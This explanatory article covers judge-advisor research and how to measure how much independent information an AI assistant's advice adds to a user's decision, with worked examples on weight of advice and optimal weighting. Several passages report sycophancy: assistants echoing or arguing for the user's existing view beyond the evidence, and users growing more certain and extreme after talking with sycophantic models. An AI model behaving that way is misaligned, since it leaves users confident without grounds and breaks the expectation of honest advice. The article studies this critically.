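# Measuring how much independent information an AI assistant's advice adds to a user's decisions

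## The judge-advisor experiment and the question it raises about AI assistants

Advice-taking research in psychology studies how people use someone else's opinion when the decision remains their own. In its standard method, the judge-advisor experiment, a person gives an initial answer, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. The person deciding is called the judge, and the source of the advice is called the advisor. Psychologists developed the method in the 1990s with human advisors, and researchers now also use it with AI systems, where the user is the judge and the assistant is the advisor. Using an assistant as the advisor raises a measurement problem, because people often tell it what they already think, and its answer may give them something new or only restate their own view in better words.

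A manager thinks a project will take eight weeks, describes it to an assistant, and asks whether eight weeks is enough. The assistant says that eight weeks is realistic and gives a few sensible reasons. The manager feels more confident and promises the client delivery in eight weeks. The conversation alone doesn't show whether the manager has learned anything about how long the project will take. If the assistant would have approved six or ten weeks just as readily, its answer is no evidence about the project's length, and the manager's extra confidence has no basis. The same answer would be useful evidence if the assistant would have objected to both of those estimates.

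### How the experiment works

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor method in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* because little existing research addressed advice. Studies of group decisions mostly dealt with equals who reach a joint verdict, and studies of individual decisions left other people out. Neither approach fits someone consulting a lawyer or a doctor, because two people take part but only one decides. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, the design lets researchers isolate the effect of advice from the rest of the social interaction.

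*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) used a simple version of the judge-advisor experiment. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events from the last 300 years. For each event, they typed a best estimate, plus a low and a high estimate that should enclose the true date with 95% probability. They learned only after finishing that they would answer the same questions again. In the second round, the screen showed each student's earlier estimate beside that of an advisor identified by a letter. In the sample item, which asks when the Suez Canal opened, the student's estimate is 1905 and advisor K's is 1830. The students then typed a final estimate and were free to use or ignore the advice. They never saw the correct dates, and they earned one shekel for each final estimate with a smaller error than average. This bonus rule is a payoff function, a rule for scoring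 a decision once the truth is known.

The canal opened in 1869, so the student in the sample item guessed 36 years too late and the advisor 39 years too early. Neither knew the date, but if the student had given the advisor's guess as much weight as their own, their answer would have been off by only a year and a half.

Researchers record the judge's initial answer so they can compare the judge's error before and after the advice. They also use it to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moves from the initial answer toward the advice, divided by the full distance between the two. Without an initial answer, they cannot tell whether a judge whose final answer matches the advice followed the advisor or already held that view. Most experiments therefore ask for one, although Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, notes that some do not. A drawback is that the judge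 has to answer twice, and the second answer can differ from the first even without advice in between.

The procedure has changed little since. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, more than four-fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers without asking for it, and revise their answers, all within minutes. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applies the same steps to AI advisors. Its participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI system's prediction and written explanation before making their prediction and rating their confidence again.

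### The advisor who has not heard the judge's answer

Advisor K did not know the student's estimate of 1905. Yaniv's computer drew K's estimate at random from a pool of fifty that other people had given in an earlier study, where they were asked only to estimate the date as well as they could. Experiments with live advisors also kept advisors from knowing the judges' initial estimates. Treffenstädt describes a 2004 study by Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal in which the advisors wrote down their advice while the judges formed their initial opinions in another room. The judges then received the written advice and had no further contact with the advisors. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) describe the advisor's estimate in this method as "provided independently". To calculate how much weight the advice deserves, they treat the two estimates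 as independent draws around the true value.

In the Suez example, an advisor could become more accurate but less useful to the student. Suppose advisor K had heard the student say 1905 and had answered 1900 instead of 1830. K's error would have shrunk from 39 years to 31, but the midpoint of the two answers would have moved to 1902.5, more than 33 years too late, and the student would have gained almost nothing from the advice.

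Keeping the advisor in another room ensures that none of the advice came from the judge, but it does not make their errors fully independent, since students at one university may share the same mistaken belief about the nineteenth century. In two further classic studies by Yaniv, the advice did depend on the judge. He wanted to know how people treat advice that is close to or far from their own opinion, so the computer chose advice to suit each student's initial answer, and in one of the studies calculated the advice from it. Yaniv knew how the advice depended on that answer because he had set the rule, but someone who talks to an assistant does not know how its advice depends on what they have told it.

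In conversation the condition usually fails at the first message, because the manager's question contains the number eight. The manager could have left it out, and a note by the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* (OBHDP, 2024) contrasts the open question "How long do you think this project will take?" with a version that also suggests eight weeks. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people include their own figure in 20 to 50 percent of requests to human advisors for quantitative advice. Even an open question keeps only the first reply independent of the user's views. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions examines a single prediction that the user accepts or overrides, whereas a conversational assistant can also elaborate, answer objections and restate its position.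 In those later replies, the assistant is responding to what the user has said.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a conversation can change a model's advice. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation and how much they would keep. One group stated a provisional amount and then discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live chat. A second group did the same with another participant, and a control group decided without advice. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 of 20 queries. In the chats it named an amount about 64% of the time, and those amounts averaged £36.7, close to the £35.9 average for human advisors. Maier and colleagues conclude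 that the model came to resemble its users by accommodating their perspective. That is plausible, but a live chat differs from a direct query in other ways besides including the user's opinion, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the opinion alone.

Assistants also differ from one another. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes replies to users who leaned for or against a policy on student debt and on drug pricing. Grok, xAI's assistant, opened all six of its replies to each question with "No," whichever way the user leaned. Anthropic's Sonnet offered each time to test the user's view, then gave the strongest case for the side the user already held. Grok's verdict did not depend on the user's lean, but an assistant can ignore the user's opinion and still push an ill-founded one of its own.

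Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. A sycophantic answer can be factually correct, and an assistant can genuinely agree, be warm or change its position in response to new evidence without being sycophantic (*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, 2026).

Dependence on the user's input is broader than sycophancy, because it includes any change in the assistant's answer caused by what the user said they believe. *Pander Score* (2026) separates the two, at least for factual claims, by counting support as sycophantic only to the extent that it follows the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. The assistant's estimate should change if the manager mentions that two engineers are on leave, but not if the manager only mentions hoping for eight weeks. The manager's own estimate of eight weeks is a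 harder case, because managers know their own projects and the assistant may have good reason to treat that number as evidence and lean towards it. Doing so would probably improve the assistant's estimate, but the manager would learn nothing more from it because the improvement would come from the number they supplied.

### Five quantities

Judge-advisor studies commonly measure how far judges use the advice and how accurate they end up, and sometimes their confidence and trust as well, according to Chang. How much the advice told the judge is not on that list. With a separate advisor there was less need to ask, because the design kept the judge's own opinion out of the advice. With an assistant that has heard the user's opinion, the question needs an answer of its own, and five quantities have to stay apart:

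- Movement is how far the user's final answer has shifted from the initial answer towards the advice.
- Confidence is how sure the user is of the answer, and here it matters how much the advice changes it.
- Approval is how much the user likes the advice, or how highly they rate it and the assistant.
- Information is what the advice offers to someone who already has the user's answer. Its measure is the marginal information value, the improvement an ideal decision-maker could gain from the advice on top of what that answer already reveals.
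- Improvement in the decision is how much better the user's actual decision scores than it would have scored without the assistant.

Suppose the manager's project actually takes eleven weeks, and every week of error in the promised date, early or late, costs the firm the same amount. The manager's own estimate is off by three weeks. Each row below shows a different way the consultation could have gone.

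| What happens | Movement | Confidence | Approval | Information | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant approves any figure that a user offers; the manager promises 8 weeks | 0 | rises | high | none | 0 |
| The assistant adds 3 weeks to any figure that a user offers; the manager grumbles and promises 11 | 3 weeks | unchanged | low | none | 3 weeks |
| The assistant argues fluently for 14 weeks without evidence; the manager promises 14 | 6 weeks | rises | high | none | 0 |
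| The assistant finds that ten similar projects took about 11 weeks; the manager dismisses this and promises 8 | 0 | unchanged | low | high | 0 |
| The assistant finds the same ten projects; the manager resents the reply but promises 11 | 3 weeks | falls | low | high | 3 weeks |

In the table, the assistant that always adds three weeks improves the manager's decision even though its advice holds no information, since its reply follows entirely from the manager's own figure. An ideal decision-maker who knew that such managers guess three weeks short would have added the three weeks unaided. The real manager did not know this, so the advice helped. A printed reminder that projects overrun might have helped as much, so anyone who claims that an assistant improves decisions has to say what they are comparing it with.

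Agreement can also be informative. If an assistant had estimated eight weeks from the project plan without hearing the manager's figure, the manager's estimate would not have changed, but the manager would have had good reason to be more confident in it. The record of that exchange could look the same as the first row of the table. To distinguish the two cases, someone would have to give the assistant other figures, for this project and for others, and see whether its answers change with the project or with the figure.

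Experiments have already found several of these gaps. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study rated the AI as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than human advisors, by around 0.9 standard deviations on each. But neither their donations nor their confidence showed statistically significant differences between conditions. Donations averaged £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. Averages like these can hide individuals who moved in opposite directions. Because there is no correct amount to give, the study also has no accuracy score to show whether anyone decided better.

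*Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a similar result from medicine, where radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Confidence can also rise on its own. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research in which people who had talked with sycophantic models became more certain and more extreme in their attitudes.

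*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports influence without approval, the reverse of Maier and colleagues' result. In one of its experiments, participants received feedback and rated an unhelpful assistant as unreliable, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. How often participants followed the advice is an imperfect measure of how much it changed their answers, because it can include trials on which they would have given the same answer anyway.

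## Weight of advice: how far advice moves a decision

Researchers usually express movement, the first of the five quantities, as the weight of advice, a ratio that goes back to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

In Yaniv's question about the Suez Canal, the student first answered 1905 and the advisor answered 1830. If the student then settled on 1880, they would have moved 25 of the 75 years towards the advice, so the weight would be (1880 − 1905) ÷ (1830 − 1905) = −25 ÷ −75, or 0.33. The weight would be 0 if the student kept 1905 and 1 if they switched to 1830. The ratio is called a weight because the final answer equals 0.33 times the advice plus 0.67 times the initial answer. It falls below 0 if the student moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if they overshoot it. *Effects of distance between initial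 estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports that values below 0 or above 1 make up less than 5% of cases.

The formula does not include the correct answer, which here is the year the canal opened. The student's final answer of 1880 is only 11 years off, closer than the first answer of 1905, so the advice helped. If the canal had opened in 1905, the advice would have moved the student away from a correct answer, and the weight would still be 0.33. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats the weight of advice as a description of how people rely on AI, and appropriate reliance as something separate that is harder to measure.

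### Yes-or-no choices

A yes-or-no decision can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count switches instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements between the user and the system in which the user changed to the system's answer.

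Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications, then sees an assistant's advice on each. The officer's initial decision matches the advice on 70. On the other 30, the officer switches to the assistant's answer 12 times and keeps the initial decision 18 times. The switch fraction is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4. The agreement fraction is 0.82, but 70 of those 82 matches existed before the advice, so the switch fraction is the closer counterpart to the weight of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, finds that asking for an initial answer has become standard in recent studies of AI advice.

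According to Treffenstädt, researchers often prefer numerical tasks because counting decisions gives a coarse measure unless there are many of them. Some studies still reduce numerical answers to a yes-or-no measure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested advice from language models, counted any positive weight on its estimation questions as reliance, so a participant who moved 1% of the way to the advice counted the same as one who adopted it.

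Researchers who know the correct answers can also separate switches to correct advice from switches to wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this for decisions where the user and the AI initially disagree. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI predictions that users switch to, and under-reliance as the share of correct AI predictions that they do not switch to. Both rates account for accuracy, but they still leave out decisions where the user and the AI agreed at the start.

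### Average weights

For years the rule of thumb was that people move 20 to 30% of the way to the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, trace it to four papers published between 1997 and 2009. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found a higher average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), based on 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. This is below the 0.5 that would weight both opinions equally, although whether equal weighting would be right depends on how accurate each opinion is.

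Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The gap between low and neutral is uncertain. It was statistically significant in the paper's main regression (p = 0.037), but the discussion treats the two groups as equal. The overall average may be too high, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature.

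The narrow confidence interval is for the average across studies, not for the result of a single study. Sampling error accounted for only 0.16% of the variance in the results. The rest came from real differences within and between studies, and the variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.16. An average weight of 0.25 or 0.55 in a new experiment would therefore not be unusual. The type of question explains some of this spread. With neutrally described advisors, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one objective answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings and forecasts. A company that measures a weight of 0.5 for its assistant can't conclude from the overall average of 0.39 that the assistant is unusually persuasive.

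### Choosing and averaging

Himmelstein and Budescu looked at individual weights in three earlier studies and found three clusters: one at 0, one at 1 and one in between. An average of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that people typically move about two-fifths of the way to the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking in two steps. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Those who compromise then settle on a weight between 0 and 1. Because the model estimates the two steps separately, researchers can find, for example, that the distance of the advice from a person's initial estimate affects whether they compromise but not how far they then move.

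Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this approach to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Overall, people most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, and they seldom adopted the advice outright. But responses varied widely across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. People may be more willing to average when their own opinion is not involved. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's.

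The mix of responses affects how accurate people's final answers are. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and ten people all start at 90, an error of 10. All ten then receive the advice 115.

| What the ten people do | Mean weight | Average error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All ten move 40% of the way | 0.4 | 0 |
| Four decline, two adopt, four go halfway | 0.4 | 8 |
| Six decline, four adopt | 0.4 | 12 |

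Every row has the same mean weight, but only the first includes a person whose own weight equals that mean. In the last row, the advice left the group worse off than before.

This distinction has also changed how researchers interpret the finding by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed the data and found that the preference came from the first step, where people decline the advice, adopt it outright or compromise, and not from the weights of those who compromised. Laypeople and experts were both more likely to adopt the algorithm's advice outright. Rebholz (2023) analyzed one of the same experiments with a model that has no separate first step, and found the preference among laypeople but not among experts. Both results could be right, because experts' average weight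 may not change if they adopt an algorithm's advice more often but also decline it more often.

### Two sets of weights from one experiment

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) compared AI and human advice in an online forecasting game. The 69 participants, who took part as a course assignment, played city managers. In each round they forecast a quantity, such as the number of applications to a municipal grant program, then saw a recommendation and forecast again. The game attributed the recommendation to enterprise AI (the city's own decision-support system), personal AI (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance, so no live AI system or expert took part.

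They calculated the weights in two ways:

| Source as labeled | Pooled weight (95% confidence interval) | Averaged weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI has the highest weight by one method and the lowest by the other, although both use almost the same rounds. For the averaged weight, Liu and Sinchaisri applied the usual formula to each round, averaged the results for each participant and then averaged across participants. For the pooled weight, they multiplied the gap between advice and initial forecast in every round by a single number, and chose the number that predicted the actual revisions with the smallest sum of squared errors. The result is also an average of the individual weights, but each one counts in proportion to the square of its gap, so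 a round with a gap of 100 counts a hundred times as much as a round with a gap of 10.

Suppose a participant ignores advice that is 10 units from their own forecast in one round, and moves 70 units towards advice that is 100 units away in another. The two weights are 0 and 0.7, so the averaged weight is 0.35. The pooled weight is (10 × 0 + 100 × 70) ÷ (10² + 100²) = 7,000 ÷ 10,100, or 0.69. The high pooled weights in the experiment therefore suggest that participants moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their own forecast. The averaged weight better describes a typical round, because the pooled weight mostly reflects the large disagreements.

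Neither column supports a ranking of the three sources. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and none of the differences between the averaged weights was statistically significant. All participants also saw the sources in the same order, each on a different task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a label from the effect of its task.

The weight for one source also depends on what other advice is on the screen. When both AI recommendations appeared together, the pooled weight was 0.37 for enterprise AI and 0.28 for personal AI, with 0.35 left for the participant's own forecast. The weight covers only advice that people see, so an assistant can have a high weight of advice but little overall influence if few people consult it. In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within a time limit to open the personal AI's recommendation. They succeeded in 51% of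 rounds with a four-character code, and in 20% of rounds with a ten-character code and an eight-second limit. Twenty of the 69 participants never opened the recommendation in any of the ten rounds that required a code.

### Movement towards useless advice

People can move their estimates towards advice even when they have been told it is useless, so a high weight does not necessarily mean that the advice informed them. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) ran four experiments in which they presented the advice as useless. Participants still moved their estimates towards it, even after the researchers controlled for how far they had used it on purpose. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it, and found that the pull did not depend on the quality of the advice.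 In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, Schultze (2010) told participants that a computer had generated the advice at random and that it had no validity, but they still did not disregard it completely. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß review advice-taking together with anchoring in *Assimilation to External Cues*, since in both an outside value draws estimates towards it.

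Users may therefore give an assistant's advice some of its weight simply because they see a number. If they gave an assistant's figures a weight of 0.4 and random figures a weight of 0.15, only the remaining 0.25 could reflect their trust in the assistant. Even that trust doesn't measure how much information the advice adds. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants judged from transcripts whether people were lying, with advice from an AI of low, medium or high quality. When they did not know how accurate the advisor was, they switched to its answer at similar rates for all three, so the switch rates would not have shown which advisor was best.

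Bailey and colleagues also conclude that the perceived quality of advice predicts its weight but its actual accuracy does not. Their evidence on accuracy is thin, because they could code accuracy for only 35% of the effect sizes and left it out of the model that compared the predictors. When they analyzed accuracy alone, it did predict the weight.

The 2015 experiments on distance show that people can give weight to advice that contains no new information. In the first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between pairs of European capitals. They believed that their advisor had ranked seventh out of 100 people on the same task. A computer actually produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%. The students still moved towards the advice, and they moved further when it was further from their original estimate.

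The weight of advice can also miss ways that advice helped. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) found in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* that good advice improved people's initial estimates on later questions. A weight calculated separately for each question leaves out this gain because it measures movement from the already improved initial estimate.

### Answers that match the user's own

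If the manager estimates eight weeks, the assistant also answers eight weeks, and the manager keeps the estimate, the weight of advice is undefined because the formula gives (8 − 8) ÷ (8 − 8), or zero divided by zero. Researchers have to drop such trials, and the switch fraction likewise leaves out yes-or-no trials in which the advice matches the user's first answer. Exact matches on numerical questions are usually rare when advisors have not heard the judge's answer, but they could make up most of the data when an assistant tends to agree with its users.

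Suppose researchers randomly assign users to one of two assistants and ask both groups the same 100 questions about how many days a task will take. Whenever an assistant disagrees with a user, its estimate differs from the user's by ten days.

| | Independent assistant | Agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the user's | 20 | 80 |
| Trials left after exclusion | 80 | 20 |
| Mean weight in those trials | 0.4 | 0.6 |
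| Average movement over all 100 questions | 3.2 days | 1.2 days |

By mean weight, the agreeable assistant has more influence, although it moved its users little more than a third as far. Its 20 remaining trials are probably also unusual. If it objects only to glaring mistakes, users have the most reason to give way in those trials. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the exclusion rule depends on what each assistant answered, so the remaining trials are no longer comparable. The exclusion also leaves fewer trials. *Why not both?* (2023) reports that its tests lost much of their statistical power when it analysed only trials with an initial disagreement.

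Counting the dropped trials as zeros would lower the weights to 0.32 and 0.12, closer to the actual movement, but it would treat every agreement as ignored advice. In the first 2015 experiment, when the advice was closest to students' estimates, they kept those estimates about 80% of the time and became more confident, so the advice affected them even when it did not change their answers.

Advice that is close to the user's first answer causes a different problem. Suppose a user answers 100, the assistant answers 101, and the user ignores it but on second thought says 105. The weight is 5. If the user had drifted down to 95 instead, it would be −5. Researchers commonly truncate such values, setting those above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0. Without truncation, the two cases average 0, which is correct for a user who ignored the advice. With truncation, they average 0.5. If the assistant had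 answered 200, the same drift would have produced a truncated average of only 0.025. Truncation can therefore make an assistant whose answers are close to its users' look influential when it is not. Users also tend to keep their answer when the advice is close to it, which lowers the average, and which effect is larger will differ between datasets.

Liu and Sinchaisri dropped rounds in which the forecast and the advice were less than five units apart, truncated the rest, and also reported results under other rules. The choice of rules made little difference in their data. Across eight combinations, the weight stayed at 0.38 or 0.39 for enterprise AI, at 0.41 for personal AI and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the human expert. But the advice did not depend on the participants' forecasts and was seldom close to them, so the five-unit rule removed only 3 of 414 rounds. The same rule could remove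 most of the data for an assistant that is given the user's forecast before it advises.

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose replacing the ratio with a regression that estimates how strongly final answers depend on the advice. The regression does not divide by the gap, so near matches no longer produce extreme values and exact matches can stay in the dataset. However, exact matches still do not help to estimate the weight. When the advice and the initial answer are both eight weeks, any weighted average is also eight weeks, so weights of 0.1 and 0.9 predict the same final answer. This is true whether the assistant worked out eight weeks from the project plan or repeated the manager's figure.

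## Egocentric discounting: how much weight advice deserves

Egocentric discounting means giving advice less weight, relative to one's own opinion, than its accuracy warrants. An average weight of 0.39 doesn't prove that people do this, because a researcher can call a weight too low only after working out what weight the advice deserved. For example, an expert should move less than halfway towards a beginner's guess, and nobody should move at all towards a copy of their own answer with random changes added.

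### The best weight

Suppose neither the user nor the assistant tends to guess too high or too low. The user's errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of s_J and the assistant's a typical size of s_A. The correlation between the errors, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and approaches 1 if the two nearly always miss together. If the user gives the advice a weight of w, the final error is (1 − w) times the user's error plus w times the assistant's. The expected squared error is therefore

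(1 − w)²·s_J² + w²·s_A² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_J·s_A

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, which gives

best weight = (s_J² − r·s_J·s_A) ÷ (s_J² + s_A² − 2r·s_J·s_A)

Bednarik and Schultze derive the version for independent errors, where r is 0 and the formula shrinks to s_J² ÷ (s_J² + s_A²).

If a user's estimates are typically 10 days off and an assistant's are typically 6 days off, with independent errors, the best weight on the assistant's advice is 100 ÷ 136, or 0.74. The user's typical error then falls to 5.1 days, which is lower than the assistant's, so the user's own estimate still deserves some weight. A user who moved only 39% of the way toward the advice would be discounting it and would typically be 6.5 days off. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the best weight would be 1, because the user's estimate would add nothing to the assistant's.

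When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 for every correlation below 1. The squared error that remains is (1 + r) ÷ 2 of the original, so the benefit varies a great deal:

| Correlation between errors | Best weight | Squared error removed | Typical error, starting from 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 7.1 days |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 8.7 days |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5% | 9.7 days |

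A user who moves exactly halfway in the last row has weighted the advice perfectly but gained almost nothing from it, so you can't tell how much advice helped someone just from knowing they gave it the right weight.

Now suppose the assistant has no estimate of its own. It takes the user's figure, which is typically 10 days off, and changes it at random by a typical 7.5 days. Its answers are then typically 12.5 days off, and its errors correlate at 0.8 with the user's. The numerator of the formula becomes 100 − 0.8 × 10 × 12.5, which is 0, so the advice deserves no weight. Moving 39% of the way towards it would raise the user's typical error from 10 days to 10.4.

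This assumes that neither the user nor the assistant has a constant bias. For example, managers who always underestimate by three weeks should fully accept the advice of an assistant that adds three weeks to any estimate they give it.

### When a low weight costs little

Small mistakes in weighting advice add little error, because the error curve is almost flat near its lowest point. A user who gives advice a weight of w when it deserves w* gets 1 − (1 − w ÷ w*)² of the available reduction in squared error. Half the deserved weight still achieves three-quarters of that reduction. If the advice is as accurate as the user's own estimate and deserves a weight of 0.5, a weight of 0.39 achieves 95%.

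This holds only for people who compromise between their own estimate and the advice. If 39% of a group adopt equally accurate advice outright and the rest reject it, the average weight is still 0.39, but the group gains no accuracy.

*Naïve realism and capturing the “wisdom of dyads”*, by Liberman, Minson and colleagues, reports an experiment that suggests how much accuracy people lose by underweighting advice. The researchers asked 130 Israeli business students what percentage of their peers shared their views on political issues, such as returning the Golan Heights to Syria in exchange for peace. After seeing a partner's estimates, the students revised their own, and their average error fell from 18.4 to 16.8 percentage points. Simply averaging their estimates with their partner's would have cut the error by 2.5 points instead of 1.6, so the students got about two-thirds of the gain from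 averaging.

Users also have to guess how accurate they and their advisor are, and Bednarik and Schultze worked out what happens when users guess wrong. In the example where the user's typical error is 10 days and the assistant's is 6, the user's squared error is 2.8 times the assistant's. A user who misjudges that ratio by a factor of three, in their own favor, will think the two are about equally accurate and give the advice a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.74. Their squared error still falls by 65%, compared with 74% for perfect weighting. A user who made the same misjudgment but always picked the estimate that seemed better would keep their own, and their error would not fall at all.

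A weight well below 0.5 can also be correct. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, point out that advice from one equally competent person deserves a weight of 50% from an individual but only 33% from a pair, because the pair's answer already combines two opinions. In their first experiment, individuals moved 36% of the way to the advice and pairs moved 23%, about two-thirds as far. Relative to what the advice deserved, pairs therefore discounted it no more than individuals did.

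Minson and Mueller, whose earlier study had found the same difference, objected that this reasoning requires the pair to hold two independent opinions. Two people who start talking before either has settled on an answer may converge on the first number mentioned. On nine of the fifteen questions in that first experiment, pairs were no more accurate than individuals, with an average error of 15.8 percentage points for both. Yet pairs moved only 22% of the way toward the advice, compared with 34% for individuals. Schultze and colleagues conclude that pairs use advice less whether or not their accuracy justifies it.

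However, equal accuracy is weaker evidence against the pairs than it seems. If the advisor shares the pair's mistaken beliefs, the pair may be hardly more accurate than one person, but the best weight for the advice is still one-third. It rises towards one-half only if the pair's errors are more similar to each other than to the advisor's. The same arithmetic applies to a manager who averages estimates with a colleague before consulting an assistant.

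### Why people discount advice

People discount advice in experiments where the deserved weight is known. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) showed 46 participants a cloud of moving dots for half a second and asked which way it was drifting. Participants then saw an artificial adviser's answer, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Across seven advisers, some better and some worse than the participant, advisers and participants were about equally accurate, with 45% of the advisers' answers and 46% of participants' first answers falling within 10 degrees of the truth. Zonca and colleagues therefore set the benchmark weight for advice at 0.5, which is right for equally accurate sources however correlated their errors are. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.36.

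Yaniv attributes the discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. That would make some discounting sensible, since it is harder to trust an opinion without knowing the reasons for it. Soll and Mannes tested this explanation by taking away the information participants had used for their first estimates (*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*). Participants discounted the advice just as much without that information.

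In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) swapped the labels on people's own answers and the advice they received. In the first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers beside one from "another participant". For one country, the answer labeled as theirs was a number the researchers had made up, and the supposed advice was their real answer. About three-quarters did not notice. If people favored their own answers because they remembered good reasons for them, they should have preferred the "advice". Instead, in this and three further experiments, they leaned towards the answer they believed was their own.

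Overconfidence also explains only part of the effect. Soll and Mannes found that participants overrated themselves relative to their advisers, but the discounting remained after the analysis accounted for this. Zonca and colleagues' participants discounted advice even though they estimated their own accuracy at 55% and the advisers' at 56%. In a second experiment, the researchers told 43 new participants how accurate they and each adviser were, and the discounting persisted.

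Three findings count against a third explanation, that people anchor on their own first answer and adjust too little. Anchoring usually fades quickly, but Trouche and colleagues cite evidence that people discount advice even after doing several other tasks in between. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* adds that people discount advice they receive before seeing the question, when they have no first answer to anchor on. People also often ignore advice entirely or adopt it outright, which doesn't look like insufficient adjustment.

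Having an opinion of one's own seems to affect how people use advice. According to Trouche and colleagues, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who had not yet formed an opinion used other people's in a largely unbiased way. Liberman and colleagues think people discount advice because they believe in their own objectivity. Their participants rated their own estimates as less biased than their partner's, and the larger this difference, the less they used the partner's estimate. Participants who had to rate both estimates for bias before revising their own gave the partner's more weight than those who rated them afterwards.

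Trouche and colleagues suggest that wariness is a sensible default because people who offer information have their own interests. Their experiments support this mainly by weakening other explanations. Effort may also matter when the advice comes from an AI. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the decisions went on. They accepted more when the AI stayed silent on some decisions, apparently because they spent less effort reconciling its advice with their own view. Participants with little confidence in their expertise tended to accept less when the AI was sometimes silent.

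These causes can operate together. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* makes this point about anchoring and unequal access to reasons. None of the experiments shows how much each cause contributes.

### Using too little advice and trusting the wrong advice

A user can lose accuracy by following too little advice overall or by following the wrong advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems with signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell two kinds of event apart. For cases where the user and the AI initially disagree, they compare how often users switch to the AI's answer when it is correct and when it is wrong. The gap between the two rates reflects discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. The overall level of switching reflects response bias, a general readiness to accept or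 reject advice.

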